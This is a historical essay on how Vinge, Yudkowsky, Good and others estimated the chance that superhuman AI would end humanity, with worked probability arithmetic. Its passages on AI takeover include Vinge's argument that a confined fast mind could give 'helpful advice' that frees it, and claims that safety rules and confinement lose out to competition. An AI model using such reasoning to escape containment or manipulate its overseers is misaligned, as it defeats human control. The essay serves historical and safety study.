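# What early singularitarians said about the chance that AI would end humanity, 1993–2010

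## Who were the singularitarians, and what counts as a statement of probability?

The singularitarians were a small, mostly American circle of programmers, writers and researchers who argued from the early 1990s that machines more intelligent than people would arrive within a few decades. They used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which they expected prediction to fail or change to accelerate sharply. The best known were Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who tried to turn the idea into a movement.

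In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. Merely thinking the event likely did not qualify. A looser sense of the word covers anyone who thinks the Singularity is possible and works to bring it about or shape it, which includes people like Vinge, who was somewhat uneasy about its approach.

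### Good's argument

The singularitarians' reasoning is older than their movement. In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and, at some stage, to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime codebreaking colleague, sketched a mechanism in 1959 and published the famous version in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

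In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) turned this into premises that critics can challenge separately. The premises are that there will be human-level AI, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence, as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse, will follow soon after that. Chalmers qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of will, or a deliberate ban.

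Chalmers also separated Good's argument from a second argument, about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky restated in 1996. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are AIs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would end the series at some point, but the argument helps explain why some people expected the whole transition to take only a few years.

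Neither argument has a premise about whether humans survive. Good did hold views on that, and they changed. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers nearly always drop both the opening and the proviso. In 1998 Good still expected an intelligence explosion, but in a biographical note that Barrat found, he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

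### The mailing lists and the institute

Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion piece and brought it to a wider audience with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Much of the later argument took place by email. The first important venue was the Extropians list. Max More, the British-born leading figure of the Extropy Institute, wrote in a 1999 post headed *Re: Nextropians* that the list began in 1991 or 1992. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who wanted to overcome the limits of biology and had little patience for talk of finite resources.

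In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a separate list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Its charter, which Yudkowsky (1999) posted as *LIST: Singularitarians*, ruled out debate on ethics and on whether a given future was desirable in principle, and referred anyone who wanted such debate back to the Extropians. Discussion of the odds of survival therefore had no real place on the new list. It took place instead on SL4, a list named for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about future technology. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 message to 6 February 2000. One early member recalls, in *My recollection of how this all got started*, that a main topic there was whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky arguing that it would be dangerous.

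The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July 2000. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the founders as Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky. That September, another Extropian asked whether the institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to practise a belief system. Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins (2000), signing as the institute's director, quoted the exchange.

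Ten years later, the institute's stated purpose had changed. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that it aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. By then much of the discussion had moved to blogs, first to Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and then to LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. In January 2013 the institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and many copies of its older papers now carry that name. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and MIRI (2013) explained that the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their names.

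The Extropians and SL4 archives are useful because people wrote things in email, including numbers, that they left out of essays. But the record is incomplete. A commenter on *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list* noted that one of the main Extropians archives stops about a year and a half before the archive of the successor list begins.

### Three schools, three kinds of claim about risk

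By 2007 people were using "Singularity" for several different ideas, which Yudkowsky sorted into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly contradict each other.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the acceleration follows smooth curves that can be used to predict when a technology will arrive. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI by 2030 gives a date but leaves open whether humanity would survive afterwards. To estimate the danger from the curve, a forecaster has to add a premise, for example that new technology has done more good than harm so far and will continue to.

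Yudkowsky associated the event horizon school with Vinge. Its core claim is that greater-than-human minds will make a future different in kind from anything people have known. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, since anyone who could say where it would move could play as well as it does. Someone who holds the strong claim can call extinction possible but has no grounds for calling it likely or unlikely, and any probability they gave would only reflect their ignorance.

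Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is Good's feedback loop. Its strong claim compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, because the outcome depends on whether each improvement sets off, on average, more or less than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process keeps growing, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements. If the strong claim is right, the first AI to cross the threshold soon surpasses everyone else, and the future depends largely on what that AI is trying to do.

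This school can therefore make claims about risk that the strong event horizon view rules out. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues returned to the example of Deep Blue to argue that people may be able to know an AI's goals without being able to predict its actions. You could not learn by inspecting the program that it will beat Kasparov, but you might learn that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. This seems to be the better of the two uses of the chess example, at least for a program whose workings people can read.

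The schools are more useful for classifying arguments than people. Vinge's essay quotes Good at length and describes a runaway of ever more intelligent machines, which is the third school's idea. Someone who extrapolates Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, to 2099 and expects superhuman AI before then contradicts two strong claims, that progress should speed up after the AI arrives and that nobody should be able to forecast what the AI does.

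### Four ways to state a risk

What these writers said about survival comes in four forms. The examples in this list are invented.

- A number: "There is a 20% chance that machines will have killed everyone by 2100."
- A bound or comparison: "Humanity's chances are better than even." This fits 51% and 99% equally well.
- A verbal claim: "A superhuman AI will be dangerous by default." It gives no figure, and "by default" carries a silent exception for the case where somebody takes the right precautions.
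- A conditional claim: "If anyone builds a superhuman AI, there is an 80% chance that it kills us." This leaves open whether anyone will build one.

Statements often mix the forms. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues put a verbal claim inside a conditional one when they wrote that human survival "would become unlikely" if AIs found uses for the Earth's energy that served their goals better than supporting human life. In the same paper, they said that predicting a good or bad outcome was not their job, since intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already settled.

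In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good gave a lower bound on a probability. He called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century and would be the last invention people need make. His claim covers both events together, so it implies that each is more likely than not. If "last invention" still depends on his proviso that the machine be docile, Good was also giving better than even odds that the machine would be controllable. It is hard to tell whether he meant to say that much.

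The conditional form causes the most confusion. Suppose the invented 80% applies only if someone builds superhuman AI, and there is a 50% chance of that happening. The overall risk from that route is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40%, so a person who gives the conditional figure of 80% may agree completely with a person who gives the overall figure of 40%. If two people both say "40%" but one of them means "given AI", that person's overall figure is only 20%, assuming the same 50% chance.

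The overall risk of extinction also includes the worlds without AI. If other disasters would kill everyone in 10% of those, they add 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the total comes to 45%. The general rule, with E for extinction and A for the building of superhuman AI, is:

P(E) = P(E given A) × P(A) + P(E given not A) × P(not A)

Bounds shrink in the same way. If the claim is "Better than even that AI kills us, if anyone builds it", and there is a 50% chance that someone builds it, we can conclude only that the overall risk is above 25%.

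A writer can believe that AI is deadly "by default" and still expect humanity to survive, because the overall risk also depends on whether somebody solves the problem of giving AI good goals. Suppose an AI would kill everyone 80% of the time without a solution and never with one. If the chance of a solution is 50%, the risk if AI is built is 40%. If the chance that AI is built is also 50%, the overall risk is 20%.

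### What "humanity does not make it" can cover

Even a plain number is of little use unless we know which event it describes. The most obvious event is an AI destroying people, either out of hostility or because it wants the matter and energy they depend on. Many Extropians were equally concerned about nanowar, a war fought with self-replicating molecular machines, which would not require superhuman AI and could come earlier. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document from around 2000, has a section on what to do if nanotechnology arrives first. Nuclear war and other disasters could also end humanity. Yudkowsky's 1999 figure of 30% was humanity's chance of survival, so it cannot be converted into a 70% chance of death by AI.

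Replacement by successors is the strangest entry, because not everyone counted it as a loss. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky allowed that someone could expect the Singularity to "exterminate humanity and go on to better things" and still be a Singularitarian, provided they expected to die with everyone else. He also considered a future in which superintelligences break people up for "spare atoms", and wondered whether they might be right to do it. The welcoming attitude to successors has lasted. After veterans of the Extropians list met online in January 2026 to debate AI again, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) said that the future belongs to AIs and that people should think of them as "our mind children".

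Uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, makes it even harder to say what counts as human survival, because people disagree about whether the copy is the same person. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a hostile or indifferent AI, 10% to nanowar and other disasters, 20% to a future in which uploads and machine descendants have peacefully replaced flesh-and-blood people, and 40% to a future in which flesh-and-blood people live on. Asked for the chance that humanity survives, the forecaster could honestly answer 40% or 60%, depending on whether uploads and machine descendants count as humanity.

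## How likely did Vernor Vinge think human extinction was?

Vinge never gave a probability of human extinction, although the best-known line of his 1993 essay can sound like a forecast of it. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He then asked whether events could be guided "so that we may survive", which assumes that people might outlive that era.

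Vinge seems to have used "the human era" to mean the time when humans are the most capable minds on Earth and progress moves at the speed of human thought. His closest comparison for the end of that era was the rise of humankind among the animals. Most other animals survived it, but what happened to them afterwards depended largely on people. Even in the best future Vinge could imagine, the human era ends, though nobody has to die for that to happen. People become their own successors, and those who prefer to remain unchanged are treated kindly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

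Vinge was much more definite about when superhuman intelligence would arrive. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines for thirty years, while the predicted date kept moving later. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. This implies that he thought a date outside that window fairly unlikely, but it could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance. The prediction also covers more than AI, because Vinge counted four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Even an exact probability for the window would therefore not tell us how likely he thought superhuman AI was.

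Vinge also allowed that the runaway might never happen. At a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the hardware of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off and the runaway might never start.

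### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it or lock it up

In 1993 Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He still doubted bans in 2008, when the technologist David Orban interviewed him. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban (2024) recalls the two agreeing that attempts to suppress research might drive it to places where it is harder to control.

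A deliberate ban is one of the defeaters Chalmers later allowed for, and Vinge in effect predicted that it would fail. He did not discuss what might make a ban work, such as rivals being able to inspect each other's laboratories, or a danger so obvious that rivals see no advantage in winning the race. His inference is plausible, but his argument does not justify saying "it will".

Vinge doubted that physical confinement would hold a superhuman machine. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, had argued in 1986 that physical confinement or built-in rules would let people examine and use such a machine's results safely. Vinge answered the first idea with a thought experiment in which you are shut in your house, with a narrow data link to keepers who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that, given some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful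 advice" that would incidentally set you free.

At a million to one, five years of your planning take less than three minutes of the keepers' time, and an hour of their time gives you 114 years. Vinge called a human-level mind running this fast "weakly superhuman". He thought that a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as ours differs from a dog's, and that a thousand years of thinking by a sped-up dog mind might never produce a single human insight. His argument therefore concerned the kind of superhuman mind that should be easier to confine.

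The argument works well against keepers who want to follow the machine's advice, because any useful advice also gives the machine some influence over them. It works less well against keepers who accept only answers they can check for themselves, such as mathematical proofs. These keepers would get less out of their machine, though, and a less careful rival might overtake them. Vinge also assumed that the machine would want to get out.

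Vinge used competition again to answer Drexler's other idea, which was to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. This argument depends on how much safety reduces a machine's ability. If a machine could have goals that were good for people and be just as capable, the competitive pressure would mostly disappear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised something close to this objection in 1998. He wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would not "revolt" merely because it was intelligent. He thought a superintelligence devoted to turning the universe into park benches was perfectly possible, but found it hard to see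 why anyone would build one.

If every step of Vinge's argument holds and superhuman minds are possible, some of them will exist outside human control. Whether people survive then depends on what those minds do, and Vinge did not think this was settled in advance. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which nobody can stop but something small can start. He wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so can make the outcome less hostile, although he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

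### Animals, servants and Good's Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that the post-human era could be "pretty bad" and that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility". The essay gives no more precise estimate of the chance of extinction. His wording rules out 0% and suggests that he did not think extinction certain, but it is consistent with almost any probability in between.

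He then described an outcome he thought might be scarier. He pointed to the many different ways people treat animals, and said a world run by superhuman minds would still have plenty of work for minds of about human ability. Some of these might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like us, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put a person in a mental hospital in 1993. None of them need be flesh and blood, Vinge wrote, yet they might be the closest thing left to what we call human. In that case, as with uploads, it is hard to say whether humanity would have survived.

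The comparison with animals is weak evidence about the odds. People have wiped out some species, farmed others, made pets of a few and ignored most, so the comparison suggests a range of possible fates but doesn't show how likely each one is. Vinge himself came to doubt that it was the right comparison. In an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, later attached to his 1998 replies to critics, he proposed bacteria and business corporations as better models. Bacteria swap genes so freely that the losers of a contest often contribute to later solutions, and when a company fails, its people and their knowledge usually carry on. He wrote that a world of superhuman minds that merge and split this easily would still be frightening, but "it need not be one of cold extinction". Still, in his notes for a talk to programmers, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed our treatment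 of animals under "nightmare analogies".

Vinge's 1993 essay gives one argument for expecting superior minds to be kind. He credited it to I. J. Good, though he could not find where Good had written it, and paraphrased this "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." People have a practical reason to follow the ordinary golden rule, because those they treat well may be able to return the favour. That reason is weaker when a human deals with a chimpanzee, or a superintelligence with a human, because the inferior can do little in return. Vinge admitted that the payoff was hard to put into words and that most of his friends did not believe in the rule. He suggested only that if humans managed to follow it, which he did not claim they had, this might be some sign that superior minds could be kind too.

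### Making people more intelligent instead

Vinge devoted much of the essay to an alternative he called intelligence amplification, or IA, in which computers help people become superhuman. He expected it to be much easier than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a human mind. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His suggestions ranged from chess tournaments for teams of people and computers to implants in the optic nerve.

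Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a clearly safer route, but in the end he was sure only that it might give people more options. One reader of his draft objected that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be "much more benign" than an amplified person.

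Twelve years later, Vinge (2005) made a better argument for it in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He suggested that amplified researchers would have a chance of keeping up as events approached the runaway, and that large numbers of thoughtful people connected by the internet could offer "some safe counsel". He still took the old objection seriously, so he wanted the research to be public and its benefits widely shared. By 2010 he was treating speed as the main issue. Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, but that it could also come gradually.

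### Can anyone give odds on an unknowable future?

In the essay, Vinge described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". Anyone who takes the wall literally holds the strong event horizon claim and has no grounds for giving odds on survival. Robin Hanson tried to persuade Vinge to drop the idea of a wall. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen wrote commentaries, Vinge replied, and the Extropians list then held an open discussion for two weeks in September 1998. The invitees who wrote no commentary included Good and Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list.

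Vinge had told an interviewer that the future would be as incomprehensible to us as our world is to a goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, and that humans, who can, should be able to grasp the general nature of much more capable minds. He thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down analysis.

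In his commentary, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that we can predict the future without being certain of it if we have grounds for thinking some outcomes likelier than others, as people did before the 1996 American presidential election. Bostrom argued in his that if the Singularity were truly unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help. This is a serious problem for the avalanche passage, because anyone who wants to nudge the initial conditions has to believe that some nudges make extinction less likely than others, which is already a rough judgement of probability.

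Vinge wrote that he had started only from the claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and he called this mild version "still very credible". He still intuitively favoured the strong version, though he had come to find Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He also wrote that if the change came slowly, speculating about what superhumans would be like was "a matter of life and death". The mild version leaves room for rough odds of extinction, but Vinge did not give any.

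Vinge said more about destruction than he had in 1993. Replying to the novelist David Brin, who had set out three possible futures, he wrote that a Singularity "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". He called self-destruction without a Singularity "quite a plausible scenario", and thought it explained better than the Singularity why we see no sign of other civilisations in space. These remarks should not be combined into a forecast, because Vinge warned at the start of his replies that his conjectures and scenarios were not consistent with each other. He preferred to think in scenarios, and in the 2005 talk to programmers he advised his audience not to accept "a single grand projection".

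### The speed of the takeoff

From 1998 on, Vinge's worries about the Singularity itself centred on speed. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years or decades, so people have time to plan and experiment. In a hard takeoff, it takes at most a few hundred hours, according to notes he added to the essay in 2003 (which appear in Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*). In his September 2005 talk, he said it might take no more than 100 hours, and called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" that might arrive like an earthquake, beyond any rational planning. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff.

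The worst case Vinge described was an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to get superhuman intelligence would win permanently. They would spy on each other with better and better technology until the race came down to a few final hours, in which both would take very big risks. In 1998 he wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

In 1998 Vinge told Max More that he expected the transition to be "superfast", and that a slow one would be "ever so much safer". He gave two of his reasons for expecting a fast transition in a later essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Gizmodo excerpted. Malicious software such as the Slammer worm had already shown how quickly something could spread through computers, and early humans had changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals could.

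These views suggest a substantial risk, since Vinge expected a hard takeoff and found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about one. But he did not say how likely a hard takeoff was to kill everyone, and he sounded more relaxed when the subject came up directly. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup that can function without massive connectivity. The host asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill us but not yet wise enough to keep us. Vinge joked that it would be "about four hours," which would still be plenty of time for AIs to kill us in a takeoff that lasts a hundred hours.

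Vinge repeated the backup argument in 2010, telling the AI conference that disasters can happen to any kind of being and that "Humans are the all-purpose backup." This argument gives a superintelligence a selfish reason to keep some people alive, which the Meta-Golden Rule did not. But it would protect only enough people to serve as a backup, and only until the machines could build a better backup.

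### "The most likely non-catastrophic outcome"

From at least 2005 to 2010, Vinge described the Singularity as the most likely future short of catastrophe, which was the closest he came to ranking the possible futures. In April 2005 he called it "the most likely of the non-disasters". That September he described it as "not at all a sure thing" but still the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. In his notes for the 2007 talk, he called it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". He repeated this in 2010 and kept 2005–2030 as the window for the Singularity.

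The Long Now summary omits the qualifier and has Vinge calling the Singularity the most likely outcome, which is a different claim. A forecaster who gives 60% to catastrophe, 25% to a Singularity that people survive, and 15% to a future in which machines never overtake us could honestly use Vinge's phrase while expecting catastrophe. A forecaster who gives those outcomes 5%, 90% and 5% could also use it. The phrase also doesn't separate AI from other dangers, because a Singularity that went badly would itself be a catastrophe, as Vinge acknowledged in September 2005.

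Vinge talked about nuclear war more than any other catastrophe. In the 2007 notes he wrote that fear of nuclear terrorism had made people forget the years from 1970 to 1990, when states might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days, "perhaps without any conscious political trigger". He thought a return to mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it, was very plausible. He called the combination of MAD and environmental stress "a very plausible civilization killer". However, he was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, and in 1998 he had agreed with the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg that nuclear wars would probably do little to slow technical progress.

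Vinge's 2007 talk was about futures in which software never catches up with hardware and superhuman AI never arrives. Without a Singularity, he wrote, humanity's chances of surviving the century "might become more dubious", because the threats from war and the environment would remain. He described a peaceful golden age but thought it much less plausible than a "Wheel of Time", in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He added that almost nothing is known about such cycles "except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth". He thought self-sufficient settlements in space were the best hope for long-term survival. On this view, preventing superhuman AI would remove one danger but leave humanity exposed to the others for longer.

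He still held this opinion in 2013, when the website Edge asked a group of thinkers what people should be worried about. In *MADness*, Vinge (2013) chose war between great powers. He wrote that it would rank first by "likelihood*destructiveness" for as long as humanity remained within range of its own weapons, but he gave no figure for either factor.

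## Why did Yudkowsky want AI quickly while giving humanity a 30% chance?

Yudkowsky wanted AI quickly because he thought humanity would probably destroy itself without it. In March 1999 he wrote on the Extropians list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He expected nanowar, a war fought with nanotechnology, before 2015 and possibly as early as 2003. A seed AI would start below human level and redesign itself until it surpassed people. His most realistic date for one was 2020, which was later than he expected nanowar. On the most optimistic estimate, his own project, Elisson, might succeed by 2006. Den Otter, a fellow Extropian, quoted all these figures in a reply on 25 March.

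Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent AI had only an even chance of treating people well, but he wanted one anyway because he thought people's chances without it were far worse.

### The hurry came before the deadline

Yudkowsky seems to have wanted speed before he made this argument for it. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which would explain why it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine. He wrote that there was more to nanotechnology than material abundance and that ways of enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful, but he did not warn about weapons.

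By 1999 Yudkowsky regarded the same technology as the most likely cause of human extinction. He already wanted to go fast, which gave him a motive to find reasons for it, so his numbers deserve some suspicion. By his own account, though, the danger was an unwelcome discovery. In March 2000 he wrote that he had let go of an "irrational prejudice" in favour of the Singularity happening and "admitted the possibility of nanowar".

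### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky made the case most fully in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. He considered AI the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He therefore argued that the project should aim to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, though he did not think these target dates were the most likely ones.

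He estimated the deadline using "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) time, his term for the date a technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and no other item on his list sped it up. For nanotechnology, he gave a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a midpoint of 2012. After a series of reported breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040.

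To beat nanotechnology, then, AI had to arrive about ten years earlier than it otherwise would, and uploading about thirty years earlier. Yudkowsky thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate, so ten years looked possible. He called speeding up uploading by thirty years "basically impossible". He also thought it would take too long to make people more intelligent, the route Vinge had hoped might be safer. When another list member, Lyle Burkhead, said he preferred that route, Yudkowsky replied in April 1999, "Well, I'm in a bigger hurry." He thought any major enhancement would have to begin in infancy, and in *The Plan to Singularity*, he did not expect such children to contribute until 2030.

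Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology could kill everyone because he expected powerful organisations to develop military uses for it as fast as they could while trying to keep them from everybody else. They would use the weapons for blackmail or attack as soon as they had them, and individuals would try to break into the systems or seize power. He thought nuclear weapons had several built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lacked them. He believed most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties, and saw "a significant probability" that nobody would survive.

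This is the weakest part of the case. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into war and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or what it could do at each. He gave a detailed distribution for when nanotechnology would arrive but none for how likely it was to cause extinction, although the chance of extinction matters more. An arrival date of 2010 is no reason to rush AI if people have a 90% chance of surviving nanotechnology.

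Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive even if nanotechnology arrived before AI. *The Plan to Singularity* proposes designing self-sufficient space stations in advance, so that people could launch them soon after the breakthrough. It also proposes preparing a crude seed AI for the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching more widely, as Deep Blue did at chess, and Yudkowsky thought preparing it was the most effective precaution. He also thought a nuclear war set off by the prospect of nanotechnology would probably not wipe out humanity. It might set civilisation back ten or fifty years, after which people would face the same race between nanotechnology and AI.

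Yudkowsky argued in October 1999 that nobody could suppress nanotechnology or AI indefinitely, because both would keep getting easier until one person could build them alone, so people could only steer towards one or the other. This resembles Vinge's argument that the Singularity will happen if it can, and it has a similar gap. A ban that held for thirty years would have given uploading time to arrive, even if no ban could last for ever.

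### What the percentages were percentages of

The Extropians used "Power", a word from Vinge's fiction, for a being far more intelligent than any human. By 2000 Yudkowsky was also writing about a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run the matter of the solar system and protect everyone living in it. His figures from the period use both words.

| Date | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | At most 30%, "probably less" | Humanity survives |
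| 25 March 1999 | 50% | The Powers treat people well |
| 25 March 1999 | At most 1% | A given person becomes the only human Power, if there can be only one |
| 21 October 1999 | Between 10% and 60% | Humanity survives a Singularity |
| 9 January 2000 | 50% | AI causes human extinction (den Otter's figure, which Yudkowsky accepted) |
| 14 March 2000 | At least 30% | A Sysop works |
| 14 March 2000 | At most 0.1% | Uploading works for a given person without a Sysop, once the technology exists |
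| 18 March 2000 | Between 10% and 70% | A Sysop works (revised) |

The 30% figure from 1999 covers every danger humanity faces, while the 30% figure from 2000 concerns only whether a Sysop would do its job.

The 50% reflected Yudkowsky's uncertainty. He called people's treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip" and added, "I just don't know." He was no surer in October, when a list member named Xiaoguang Li put the chance above 99% that people would matter less to a Power than virus particles matter to a person. Yudkowsky answered with his range of 10% to 60% and said he could be missing something in either direction. He reasoned that intelligent species should have arisen hundreds of thousands of times already, but he could think of no outcome of a Singularity that could have happened so often. This bothered him, and he concluded that people were overlooking some basic factor.

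The following calculation uses Yudkowsky's statements to check the figures from March 1999 against one another, but he did not make it himself. On 25 March he wrote that the coinflip chance, after allowing for its preconditions, was larger "by an order of magnitude" than the chance of all other happy outcomes combined. Let r be the chance that AI arrives before nanowar, which was presumably the main precondition.

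- AI arrives in time and treats people well: 0.5r
- All other happy outcomes, at a tenth of that: 0.05r
- Humanity survives: 0.5r + 0.05r = 0.55r

If survival is 30%, r is 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%. AI then arrives in time but turns out hostile in 0.5 × 0.55 of all cases, or about 27%. Hostile AI accounts for about 27 points of the 70% chance that humanity does not survive, and AI arriving too late accounts for the other 43. The 70% is therefore not the risk from nanotechnology alone, since more than a third of it comes from hostile AI.

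The reconstruction also explains why Yudkowsky wanted AI quickly. If all the other happy outcomes belong to worlds without timely AI, humanity's chance of survival in those worlds is 0.027 ÷ 0.455, or about 6%, compared with 50% in worlds with timely AI. If his efforts could raise r from 55% to 75%, the overall chance of survival would rise from 30% to about 39%. He could therefore support the plan even knowing that it would also raise the chance of dying at the hands of an AI, from 27% to about 38%.

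These numbers are approximate. Yudkowsky said "no more than" 30% and "probably less", and an order of magnitude need not mean exactly a factor of ten. If the chance of survival is 20%, r falls to about 36% and hostile AI accounts for 18 points of the 80% chance that humanity doesn't survive. The calculation also assumes that a "happy outcome" means the same as humanity "making it".

A 55% chance that AI would come before nanowar also looks high given his dates, which made seed AI realistic in 2020 and put nanowar before 2015. Either he expected his own project to succeed before 2020, or his real figure for survival was well under 30%. If the chance of AI coming first were 20%, for example, the chance of survival would be 11%.

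### "Almost regardless"

Den Otter agreed that trouble was coming but wanted to escape it by going into space, perhaps to a base on Mars, and working on uploading there. He thought Yudkowsky worried too much about nanotechnology, which was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and not enough about Powers. He argued that the only acceptable Singularity was one in which you became a Power yourself. Until that was possible, he thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity, because anyone else's Power would have you completely at its mercy.

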